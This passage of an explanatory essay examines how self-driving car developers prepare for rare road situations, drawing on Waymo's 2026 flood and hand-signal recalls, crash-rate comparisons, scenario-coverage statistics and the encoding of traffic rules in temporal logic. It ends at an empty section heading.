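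Nobody has established which of these worlds is closer to the real one, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in his slides. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) offer partial support in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, where they report that a power law describes the random variation in how both people and automated systems drive, especially at the extremes. Large deviations are far more common under a power law than under a bell curve. Doubling the size of a deviation might make it four times rarer under a power law, whereas going from three standard deviations to six on a bell curve makes it more than a million times rarer. But their finding is about how far vehicles stray from typical behaviour, not how many different kinds of surprise exist, which is what Koopman's argument depends on.

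The formula also assumes that every fix works. Koopman doubts that this is true of learned planners, and speculates that end-to-end training makes it hard to find the examples that will remove an unwanted behavior.

Designers can plan for a heavy tail by grouping rare situations, since each of the 100,000 kinds accounts for only a hundred-thousandth of the risk. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) recommends generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations. Suppose the 100,000 kinds fall into 1,000 groups of 100, and one response suits everything in a group. The car then meets each group once in a billion miles on average, and a billion miles of testing would reveal about 63% of the groups, compared with 1% of the individual kinds. Designers can also add groups they have never met by asking what could happen. Some surprises will fit no group, so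 the car also needs a general fallback.

### Flooded roads in 2026

Deep water is rare on any one street, but it is likely somewhere in a city such as San Antonio almost every year. The US National Weather Service has told drivers to turn around at flooded roads for about two decades. That one instruction applies to thousands of streets, so flooding is a good candidate for a planned response.

San Antonio's airport received 4.42 inches of rain on 20 April 2026, and two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. An empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo told NHTSA that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". Engadget's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis* reports that the flood swept the car away, and that this was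 the second flood incident involving Waymo's cars in the city within a month.

The car's sensors detected the hazard, but the car had no adequate response to it. Waymo may have had a reason for the milder response, because most standing water is shallow, and a car that stops abruptly for every puddle on a fast road risks being hit from behind. Engineers can study this difficult trade-off in advance.

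Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems and estimated that all of them had the defect. As an interim remedy, it used weather controls and map changes to avoid sending cars where and when faster roads had a high risk of flooding. It applied these restrictions to the whole fleet on the day of the incident, which shows how quickly a company can change the behaviour of shared software. But they only kept cars away from likely floods, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed its report on 6 May.

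Restrictions meant to keep Waymo's cars away from flooded streets were not enough. CBS News reports that the company paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, some of which the restrictions had apparently missed.

On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. One car still blocked traffic at a flooded junction, another broke down elsewhere, and the company paused its service at about 11 a.m. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through the water. Stopping short of deep water protects the passengers, but a car stopped in a junction obstructs everyone else, possibly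 including rescuers, so a full response to flooding also has to specify how the car gets out of the way.

These incidents support all four premises, but they are a favourable test because flooding is severe, easy to name and common enough to make the news several times a year. Designers can learn little from it about how much effort to spend on situations a thousand times rarer.

### The objection from Waymo's crash record

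Waymo's overall safety record is a good reason to doubt that work on rare cases will save many lives. Its published figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

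The percentages imply that self-driving cars had about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Many of the remaining crashes are also ordinary. Of roughly 183 injury crashes, 88 were rear-end collisions. On these figures, engineers might do more good by reducing rear-end collisions than by preparing for floods.

They might do even more good by putting more cars on the road. Waymo estimated in June that its fleet prevents one serious crash every eight days. At that rate, holding the whole fleet back for a month to prepare for rare cases would allow about four serious crashes that the cars could have prevented. The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA) represents American state road-safety offices. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, its chief executive complains that the public has expected automated vehicles to be flawless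 while quietly accepting the number of people that human drivers kill.

Waymo's comparison is careful, and its data are public. The company counts its crashes from its mandatory federal reports and compares them with police-reported human crashes in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to police. It does not adjust the human rates for serious or airbag crashes, which probably favours the human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper, applied an earlier version of the method to 56.7 million miles of Waymo driving.

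The comparison is also limited because its human benchmark leaves out freeways and does not adjust for time of day, and because none of the cities gets much snow. The estimate of crashes prevented assumes that people would otherwise have driven the same miles. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their recent miles in California without a passenger, although human taxis also drive empty between fares.

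*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reached a similar conclusion. The researchers read the federal reports on 736 crashes of automated cars between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

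The study is still a preprint, relies on Waymo's mileage figures and covers only about 50 million miles, none of them on freeways. It also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Many of the remaining rear-end crashes may therefore be ones Waymo can do little to prevent.

### What an average can hide

Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers on city streets, but much weaker evidence that no serious fault remains. If a software fault killed someone once every 100 million miles, always in the same circumstances, it would add about 2.7 fatal crashes to the 3 serious ones over 271.3 million miles. Waymo could still report 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If the company looked only at that average, it would have little reason to fix the fault quickly, even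 if it knew the cause and had a solution available.

The average counts only crashes, so it leaves out failures such as blocking an ambulance or driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, where California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars in November 2026 for repeatedly entering closed construction zones.

Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, calls a net reduction in harm a starting point. He and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, set out several conditions that a car must meet at the same time, including that it poses less overall risk than human driving, does not drive negligently and does not shift risk onto vulnerable people. On this view, a company cannot use lives saved at junctions to excuse driving into a flood that its software has detected,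 just as a surgeon with an excellent record still has to count the instruments after each operation. Waymo says that its crash figures do not settle whether its cars are "safe enough", and that it uses a separate safety case for that.

The objection succeeds against one version of the argument, which would keep the whole fleet off the road until engineers had prepared for every rare situation. If Waymo's estimate is even roughly right, that would cause more injuries than it prevented. But a company can usually keep most cars running and withdraw them only from the streets or weather where a known fault might matter while it corrects the fault. Withdrawing cars from flood-prone roads for a few hours means losing some trips, but it avoids putting passengers at risk in every storm.

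## Listing the situations, and estimating what the list misses

To prepare for rare situations, engineers first need a list of them. They can build it by reasoning about what roads are like and what people do on them, or by searching recordings of real traffic. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) points out that scenarios experts write may not resemble real driving, and that a list drawn from recordings can include only what was recorded.

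### Describing a scene in layers

If engineers simply ask what could happen on a road, they list only what they think of that day. A layered description makes them go through the parts of a scene in turn. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) lists six layers, applied here to a mattress falling off a pickup truck.

| Layer | Example |
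|---|---|
| Road, signs and signals | A three-lane freeway with a 65 mph limit |
| Roadside structures | A concrete barrier beside the left lane |
| Temporary changes | Cones closing the right lane |
| Moving objects | The truck, the mattress and a motorcycle behind the car |
| Environmental conditions | Rain at dusk |
| Digital information | A hazard warning sent by another vehicle |

An engineer can then change one layer at a time, for example by removing the cones so that the car has somewhere to swerve, or by removing the motorcycle so that the car can brake harder.

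The layers have changed. According to *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (2020), the first version had four, covering the basic road, temporary changes to it, road users and environmental conditions. None of these would have prompted an engineer to think about digital messages.

### From a sentence to exact values

Engineers write scenarios at three levels of detail, and *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) uses these levels to sort research on the subject. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as "an object falls off the vehicle ahead on a freeway". A logical scenario turns this into quantities with ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 150 metres and a speed of 50 to 70 miles an hour. A concrete scenario gives each quantity an exact value, such as 40 metres and 65 miles an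 hour, so that a simulator can run it.

A one-sentence description of a situation can cover thousands of concrete scenarios. *Identification of Challenging Highway-Scenarios for the Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2020) sorts 67,455 concrete scenarios from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, into nine functional scenarios.

Each feature added to the description of a scene multiplies the number of possible combinations. Suppose engineers describe a scene with ten features, such as road type and visibility, and allow five values for each. That gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. If each takes a minute to simulate, 1,000 simulators running in parallel would finish in about a week. With 20 features, they would need about 181,000 years.

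Some combinations are impossible, which shortens the list a little. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) starts from yes-or-no features, where *n* features give 2ⁿ classes of scenario. It arranges the features in a tree to remove classes that cannot occur, such as overtaking on a one-lane road. The tree can also be used to measure coverage. In a small example with three features and eight possible classes, the recorded drive contained one class, so coverage was 12.5%.

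Engineers can also test every pair of values instead of every full combination. Ten features with five values each give 1,125 pairs. Each test includes 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover every pair. But those tests could miss a fault that appears only when three conditions occur together, such as a wet road, a low sun and a white lorry.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo tests its cars' responses to other people's sudden moves. The company groups the resulting conflicts by their geometry and by who else is involved, then picks representative cases from each group. It chose to test many kinds of conflict rather than every variation within each kind.

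### Where the entries come from

Hazard analysis starts from the harm and works backwards. One widely used method is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Engineers first name the losses they want to prevent, such as a death. They then draw a diagram of everything that controls the car, including the planner, the brakes and the remote staff, and of the information each receives. For each control action, they ask when it would be dangerous to

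- leave it out
- carry it out at all
- do it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stop it too soon or continue it too long.

Finally, they look for reasons why the system might make that mistake. Suppose the planner fails to brake for a person crossing ahead. Dirt may be covering the camera, the software may have classified the person as a signpost, or its designers may have assumed that people cross only at crosswalks. Engineers can list all three causes before any car has encountered them. STPA doesn't estimate how often each cause will arise, and it is only as thorough as the diagram and the people studying it.

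*Workflows for safety engineers*, guidance from the car-industry standards body ASAM, describes how engineers can turn a hazard into a test. They first write down the moment just before the danger, for example when another car overtakes, merges closely in front and brakes hard. They remove details that don't matter by asking whether a truck or motorcycle could cause the same problem. Next they add a condition that marks the danger, such as a gap of under one metre at more than 10 kilometres an hour, and vary the quantities to see which matter.

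Engineers can take some situations from crash records instead of imagining them. Waymo checks its list against American crash databases. Police reports often lack detail about the moments before a crash, and they omit many minor collisions, so the company also uses dashcam footage and studies that filmed ordinary drivers. When one of its test cars encounters a conflict that isn't on the list, engineers add it. But crash records mostly describe human mistakes, so engineers would not have learned from them that software might drive past a stopped school bus to get out of the bus's way.

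Kusano and colleagues say that, after repeated checking, the list converges on a representative set for the area where the cars drive. This is Waymo's judgement of its own work, and it applies only to conflicts that other road users start, so the list would never include a flooded street. Waymo uses other methods, including hazard analysis and simulated driving, to look for unknown hazards.

Simulators can produce events that no car has recorded. *From Real-World Traffic Data* (2025) proposes altering recorded motorway scenes to create dangerous ones. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) uses a search algorithm that repeatedly changes simulated traffic to make a self-driving system crash. Starting from random scenes, the search found between 12 and 14 distinct types of collision in each run, compared with 11 for Legend, an earlier method. Four of the types had not appeared in the researchers'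 previous experiment, which suggests that even a productive search can miss a lot.

A generated scenario may also be impossible. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. One warned that simulators used to search for dangerous scenes can create unrealistic ones. Several expected companies to use world models more; these are neural networks that learn to generate driving scenes. They can produce more scenarios than any team could write, but somebody still has to judge whether each is realistic and what the car should have done.

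### An obvious omission in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car with a safety operator on board killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. At about 44 miles an hour, that left roughly 110 metres, enough room to stop.

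The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the software changed the label, it discarded the record of her earlier movement and started predicting her path again. The NTSB found that the system's designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

A pedestrian crossing away from a junction is highly foreseeable. Arizona's traffic code has a section on it, and federal statistics had shown for years that about seven in ten American pedestrian deaths happened away from junctions. Designers could have found this gap without advanced statistics. Working through the moving-objects layer should have led them to ask where people walk, and an STPA session would probably have done so too.

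The omission was only one of the causes. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while she was distracted by her phone, and it also criticised Uber's procedures for assessing risk. The system still should not have made the mistake that the operator was there to catch.

### Estimating how many future events will be new

A careful team can avoid a gap like Uber's but will still want to know how much its list leaves out. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have yet to find. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains that species seen only a few times provide evidence about those not yet seen.

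Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events, engineers have sorted them into types, and 120 of the events are the only ones of their type. If the engineers pick one event at random and look for its type among the other 9,999, they will fail to find it only if the event is one of those 120, so the chance is 1.2%. The next event on the road is in much the same position, because it too will be compared with about 10,000 others. About 1.2% of upcoming events will therefore be of a new type.

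This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If *N*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once in *n* events, then

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ *N*₁ / *n*

The algebra gives the same result. If a type has probability *p*, the chance that it is absent from *n* events and then appears in the next one is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. Its expected contribution to *N*₁/*n* is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost identical. Summing over all types gives the estimate, even if nobody knows how many types there are. If another 60 types had appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation would put the 95% range at about 0.9% to 1.5%.

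The estimate gives the share of future events that will be new, but not the number of missing types. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022) treats these as separate problems. A share of 1.2% could come from 120 types that each make up one event in 10,000, or from 12,000 types that each make up one in a million. Engineers would have to do far more work to reduce the share in the second case.

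Counting the kinds of surprise that turn up only once could help a developer tell whether surprises on the road come in a few kinds or very many, provided it keeps logging situations it has already fixed. In both of Koopman's imaginary worlds, a billion miles of testing would produce about 1,000 surprises. With 100 kinds, each would turn up about ten times, and there would be almost no one-offs. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be one-offs.

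### What the estimate assumes

The calculation treats each event as a separate draw from the same mix of types, but road events often come in clusters. If one hailstorm causes 30 cars to log the same strange event, that type no longer counts as a one-off, although the fleet has met it on only one occasion. The estimate is then too low. Engineers can reduce this error by counting each storm once instead of counting every car. The estimate is harder to correct when the company moves to a new city, because the mix of events there is different.

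The estimate also depends on how engineers divide events into types. Suppose 90 of the 120 one-offs are strange objects in the road, such as a sofa, a ladder and a canoe. If engineers put them all under "debris", the estimate falls from 1.2% to 0.3%. If they treat every event as unique, the estimate rises to 100%. A sensible approach is to group two events only when the car should respond to them in the same way. The sofa and the canoe can go together, but a sofa with a person on it needs a separate type.

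The estimate also leaves out any event that was never logged, such as a danger the car drove past without the software or anyone else noticing.

### When an event has never happened

Engineers can name some events that their cars have never encountered. As in the heavy-tail calculation, the chance of driving *n* miles without encountering an event that occurs at a rate of λ per mile is e^(−λ*n*), which falls to 5% when λ*n* is about 3. So after *n* miles without the event, engineers can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3/*n* per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

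If Waymo's cars had never encountered a particular event in their 271.3 million driverless miles, it could still happen as often as once every 90 million miles. At that rate, the fleet, which drives 4 million miles a week, would encounter it about every 23 weeks.

This calculation also assumes that the miles are independent. A tsunami would reach every car near the shore at once, so a week of driving by 3,000 cars provides only one week of evidence about tsunamis. And the rule works only for events that somebody has named, because engineers can't confirm that something didn't happen if they haven't thought of it.

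In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made a similar calculation for deaths. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher than theirs. *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026) recounts their conclusion that driving such distances is impractical as a test. Waymo has since driven almost that far, but it was carrying paying customers and changed its software along the way.

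### Studies of real scenario data

Researchers have tried to measure how much of real traffic a list of scenarios covers. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) used the highD recordings, which include more than 40,000 kilometres of driving at six motorway sites. They treated each of almost 110,000 vehicles as the self-driving car and searched the traffic around it for ten kinds of scenario, such as another vehicle cutting in. They found over 200,000 scenarios, but these covered only about 75% of the moments in the data.

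In the remaining 25%, either no other vehicle was nearby or none was doing anything on the list. Adding the category "no vehicle ahead" would have raised coverage to 100%. The authors warn that such a high score can mean very little, because a list with the single entry "driving on a motorway" would also cover every moment of motorway driving.

The ten categories also largely omitted traffic behind the car. Only one involved a main vehicle that might stay behind it throughout. This gap matters because nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes have been rear-end collisions.

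In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used the same recordings to estimate how much data a complete list would need. They trained a neural network to sort three-second scenes into categories, without defining the categories first. They then added an imaginary category that the data might have missed, and simulated drawing scenes at random until every category had appeared. The table shows how many scenes they needed for 95% confidence.

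| Number of categories | Missing type is 1 scene in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

With 64 categories, the training set's 9,841 scenes were more than enough to catch anything as common as one scene in 1,000, but with 128 they were only a third of the number needed. Most of the increase in that number probably comes from a category that contained a single scene, because by the rule of three it takes about 29,500 draws to be 95% sure of seeing something that makes up one scene in 9,841.

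So the same recordings can look complete or incomplete depending on how finely the researchers divide them. The figures are also approximate, because the full calculation required trillions of simulation runs and the researchers ran only 100,000. They had also balanced the data so that staying in lane, moving left and moving right each made up about a third of the scenes, unlike on a real motorway. The method can estimate how much data it would take to find a missing type of a given frequency, but it cannot establish whether such a type exists.

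In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) compared real and simulated traffic. They drew 18 common patterns, such as one car following another, and looked for them in 17,000 real scenes from six American cities and 2,050 simulated ones. Together, the patterns accounted for 62% of the road users.

| Pattern | Real scenes | Simulated scenes |
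|---|---|---|
| The car ahead leaves the lane at a junction | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at a junction | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| One car simply following another | 31.8% | 42.3% |

The simulator produced too much easy driving and too few complicated junctions. A car could pass thousands of these simulated tests while hardly ever practising a manoeuvre that occurs in one in twelve real scenes. The simulated traffic was largely random, so a company that designed its scenes more carefully could do better. But engineers can find a gap this way only if they have real data for comparison and somebody has drawn the missing pattern. To find unusual scenes without a drawn pattern, the researchers also trained a neural network to place similar scenes close together, so that unusual ones stand out.

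None of these studies determines how complete a list has to be before a car may drive. Song and colleagues found that the practitioners they interviewed had no established method for deciding this. Some relied partly on experience, and deadlines and budgets also limited how much they tested. The nine interviewees, seven of them contacts of the researchers, cannot represent the industry, but they came from companies that build or test these systems.

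### Can any list be complete?

Speeds, distances and angles can take infinitely many values, but this alone does not make a complete list of situations impossible, because engineers can group similar values together. A car that brakes correctly for a mattress 40 metres away will usually do so at 40.1 metres. ASAM, for example, treats visibility of up to 50 metres as a single class. Grouping can fail if the car's behaviour changes suddenly within a class.

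Marko and colleagues argue more convincingly that every specification leaves something out. Zhang and colleagues write that they know of no method for defining an operational design domain completely. Engineers could give every event a place on the list by adding vague entries such as "anything else", but they need entries specific enough to determine what the car should do.

The world also changes after engineers finish the list. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco found that they could immobilise a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. Nobody could have found this in old crash records, because people had no reason to do it to a car with a driver. Software updates can prepare cars for every encounter after the first, and companies can argue that most changes in traffic are slow, but some car still has to meet each new situation first.

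The strongest objection is that a list doesn't have to be complete. Nobody demands that human drivers foresee everything, and a list that omits only very rare or harmless events may be good enough. This standard is fair, but the 1.2% in the earlier example can't show whether a list meets it, because it counts harmless and deadly surprises equally.

A company could repeat the calculation for dangerous events alone. If it had logged 200 of them, including ten types that appeared once and five that appeared twice, about 5% of future dangerous events would be of a new type. With so few events, the 95% range would run from under 1% to over 9%. As the cars become safer, the company will have fewer dangerous events to count, so the estimate will become less precise.

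## Writing the required behaviour for one rare situation

A list entry such as "a police officer directs traffic by hand" identifies a situation but not what the car must do in it. Engineers have to define the required behaviour precisely enough for two testers watching the same drive to agree on whether the car did it.

### The parts of a specification

A complete specification has six parts. This invented example covers an officer who signals a car to stop at a junction.

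| Part | For an officer's stop signal |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Someone with authority to direct traffic signals the car's lane to stop |
| Evidence | A raised palm facing the car, from a person in police uniform or high-visibility clothing who is standing in or beside the junction |
| Required action | Stop before the junction and stay there |
| Priority | Above a green light and above keeping traffic moving, but below avoiding a collision |
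| End | The officer waves the car on, or has left and the traffic lights are working |
| If recognition fails | Stay stopped, and ask remote assistance if the officer has been out of sight for ten seconds |

The trigger, which is a fact about the road, is easily confused with the evidence, which is whatever the sensors can detect of it. A plain-clothes officer can stop traffic without showing any of the listed evidence, and a road worker in a yellow jacket who raises a palm to greet a friend may show it without directing traffic. If engineers write the trigger and the evidence separately, they can measure how often the software misses a real signal and how often it detects one that isn't there.

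Engineers also have to decide how sure the software must be. Suppose that moving off without permission is, on average, 1,000 times as costly as waiting a little too long. If *p* is the probability that the officer has waved the car on, moving is the better choice only when

*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 1,000

so *p* must be above 99.9%. The same costs would make a moving car stop for anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being a stop signal, which would include many people waving at friends. But an unnecessary stop in moving traffic can cause a rear-end crash, so it costs more than a few extra seconds at a standstill, and the threshold for stopping should be higher than 0.1%.

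A car can recognise a rare situation and still be programmed to respond wrongly. Waymo told NHTSA that its car in the San Antonio flood detected the water and slowed down. It should have stopped. The priority of each instruction also matters, because a car is nearly always following several at once. Waymo told NHTSA that its cars drove past stopped school buses in 2025 because the software ranked getting out of other vehicles' way above staying stopped.

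"Stop when an officer signals you to stop" sounds like a complete instruction, so engineers can easily forget to specify how the stop ends and what happens if the car fails to recognise the signal.

### What traffic law supplies

Engineers can take much of a specification from traffic law. Prakken's *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* examines how well the Dutch traffic code would work as instructions for a car. He finds that most of the code is concrete, because drivers need clear rules to coordinate.

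The Dutch code also settles many conflicts in advance. Traffic signs outrank general rules, and temporary signs outrank permanent ones. Traffic lights outrank signs about giving way. An authorised official's instructions outrank both signs and rules, so a driver must obey an officer who waves traffic through a red light. If two speed limits apply, the lower one counts.

In some conflicts, it is not obvious which article is the rule and which is the exception. Prakken gives the example of two articles, one forbidding drivers to block a junction and the other requiring them to follow an official's gestures. These would conflict if an officer waved a car into a junction that it couldn't clear because of a queue on the far side. Officials' instructions generally take priority, which suggests that the car should go, but a designer would still want to specify how far.

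Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act is much broader. It forbids any behaviour that causes danger on the road or impedes traffic, or that may do either. According to Prakken, it both covers dangerous behaviour that no specific rule forbids and creates an exception to a specific rule when following that rule would cause danger or impede traffic.

### Rules a computer can check

To check a rule automatically, engineers can write it in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. Amir Pnueli introduced it to computer science in 1977 for reasoning about programs. Its basic symbol, □, means "always".

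Dutch law requires drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear. If *v* is the car's speed, *t* the delay before it brakes, *a* its braking rate and *d* the clear distance ahead, the rule becomes

□ (*vt* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ *d*)

The left-hand side is the distance the car needs to stop. At 30 miles an hour, with a delay of half a second and hard braking at 6 metres per second squared, this is about 22 metres, or about 37 metres on a wet road that allows only half that braking. A computer can test the inequality at every instant of a recorded drive and find exactly when the car broke the rule.

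It can also test a path that the planner is still considering. Prakken points out that a court usually applies the law to past events, while a self-driving car has to judge its next action before taking it.

Exceptions go into the formula as extra conditions. If ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and" and → means "if … then", the red-light rule with its exception for police officers is

□ ((red ∧ ¬waved on) → ¬enter)

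In words, the car does not enter the junction when the light is red unless an officer is waving it on. Article 5 is much harder to add because it qualifies every other rule. A faithful translation would have to attach the vague condition "unless this causes danger" to each formula.

A formula also gives the right result only if the facts that go into it are correct. Dutch drivers must give way to people who move with difficulty. The rule's logic is simple, but the software has to recognise from someone's walk that they are having difficulty. Prakken lists many such terms that are clear to a person but that a car would have to recognise or judge.

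### "Practicable" and "reasonably possible"

The Uniform Vehicle Code requires drivers to stay within a single lane "as nearly as practicable", and Dutch law requires them to keep right "as much as possible". A car programmed to follow the Dutch phrase literally would drive with its wheels against the kerb. Prakken interprets the phrase as keeping as far right as is reasonable in the traffic. No fixed distance from the kerb expresses that, because half a metre might be right on an empty road but dangerous beside a row of parked cars.

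The Dutch rule for yellow traffic lights is easier to put into numbers. A driver must stop unless the car is so close to the light that stopping is not reasonably possible. At 30 miles an hour on a dry road, a car needs about 37 metres to stop if it brakes fairly gently, at 3 metres per second squared, and about 22 metres if it brakes hard, at 6. So a car 50 metres from the light has to stop, and a car 10 metres away may continue. Between 22 and 37 metres, whether it must stop depends on how hard a driver can reasonably be expected to brake, which might depend on whether a lorry is close behind.

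Designers can leave some of this vagueness in place. They can write a firm rule for each end of the range. In the middle, they can accept either decision or have the planner compare the risk of being hit by the lorry behind with the risk of entering the junction late. An automated checker would then report a fault only when the car got a clear case wrong. This works for yellow lights because the doubtful range is short and both choices within it are usually safe. It works less well for "danger", which has no single scale with clear cases at each end.

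A car can also break one rule by following another too cautiously. Prakken describes a self-driving Google car that California police stopped for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. Google had capped its speed at 25 mph for safety. The car satisfied the formula □ (*v* ≤ 35), but a long queue formed behind it. California forbids driving slowly enough to impede "the normal and reasonable movement of traffic" unless the lower speed is necessary for safe operation. A checker for that law would need definitions of "normal", "reasonable" and "necessary".

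### The hand-signal crash of May 2026

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car crashed after obeying an officer's hand signal, a kind of instruction that seems to pose few of these difficulties because a raised palm means stop.

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car-news site's summary of Waymo's recall filing, describes a Waymo car's collision at a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. The car stopped when signalled to, but cross traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also reports that the car followed the officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

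A federal crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* probably describes the same event, though the public version gives the month but not the day. According to the report, the Waymo car was travelling at 8 miles an hour when it collided with a passenger car in Austin at 10:01 a.m., and nobody reported an injury.

According to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, Waymo found that the software had recognised the stop signal but did not reliably keep following it while the officer was out of sight. The company linked no other collision to the fault. On this account, the car responded correctly at first, but the software mishandled when to end that response and what to do after losing sight of the officer.

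### "While visible" and "until released"

Two instructions that sound almost the same would make a car behave very differently in this situation:

- Stay stopped while a stop signal is visible.
- Stay stopped until released.

In temporal logic, for a car that has already come to a halt, they are

□ (visible → stopped)

□ (signalled → (stopped W released))

The W stands for "weak until". It requires the car to stay stopped until a release comes, or indefinitely if none does. The ordinary "until" would also require that a release eventually comes, which the car can't guarantee. These formulas illustrate the fault and are not Waymo's code. A learned planner might contain nothing like them.

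Suppose an officer stops a car and a truck then passes between them.

| Time | What the car sees | "While visible" | "Until released" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The officer's raised palm | Stay | Stay |
| 4 seconds | The side of a truck | No instruction from the officer | Stay |
| 7 seconds | A clear path ahead, but no officer | May go | Stay |
| 15 seconds | The officer waving the car on | May go | May go |

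The wording "while visible" can also fail when nothing blocks the view. An officer may raise a palm until the traffic halts, then lower it and turn to face the other street. Drivers have to remember the hand signal, which may last two seconds, whereas a red light stays on for as long as they have to wait.

The car therefore needs a memory. Let *held* be true when the car is under an order to stop, and let the software update it each time new sensor data arrive:

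held now = stop signal now, or (held before and no release now)

When the truck hides the officer, the software detects neither a stop signal nor a release, so *held* keeps its earlier value and the car remains stopped. If the software detects both at once, as it might when an officer holds one lane and waves another through, the stop signal takes priority. Without the part in brackets, the formula means "while visible", and the order lapses as soon as the software can no longer detect the officer's palm.

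"Until released" also causes a problem if the officer drives off in a patrol car behind the truck without releasing the self-driving car, which would then wait at a green light indefinitely. So the specification needs another way to end the order, such as the traffic lights working normally, other drivers obeying them, and nobody directing traffic for 20 seconds. But not seeing an officer is evidence that the officer has left only if the car can see where the officer was standing.

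The car can also ask remote assistance, but the remote worker may be relying on the same cameras, with the same truck blocking the view. In the January school-bus case, a remote worker gave the wrong answer to a simple question about what was in front of the car. A sensible design would let the remote worker release the car only after the view had cleared or after a phone call to the police on the scene.

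Both instructions make the car stop, so testers have to continue the test after the car has stopped to tell them apart. They could hide the officer for one second, five seconds and a minute, have the officer lower an arm, or send a second officer to take over. Each variation tests whether the car treats the order as over when it should, and a team could stage all of them at a closed junction in an afternoon.

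Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September, about four months after the crash, and The Straits Times reports that the rollout finished on 6 November. Waymo filed recall 26E087 on 19 November. AutoSpies attributes the late filing partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

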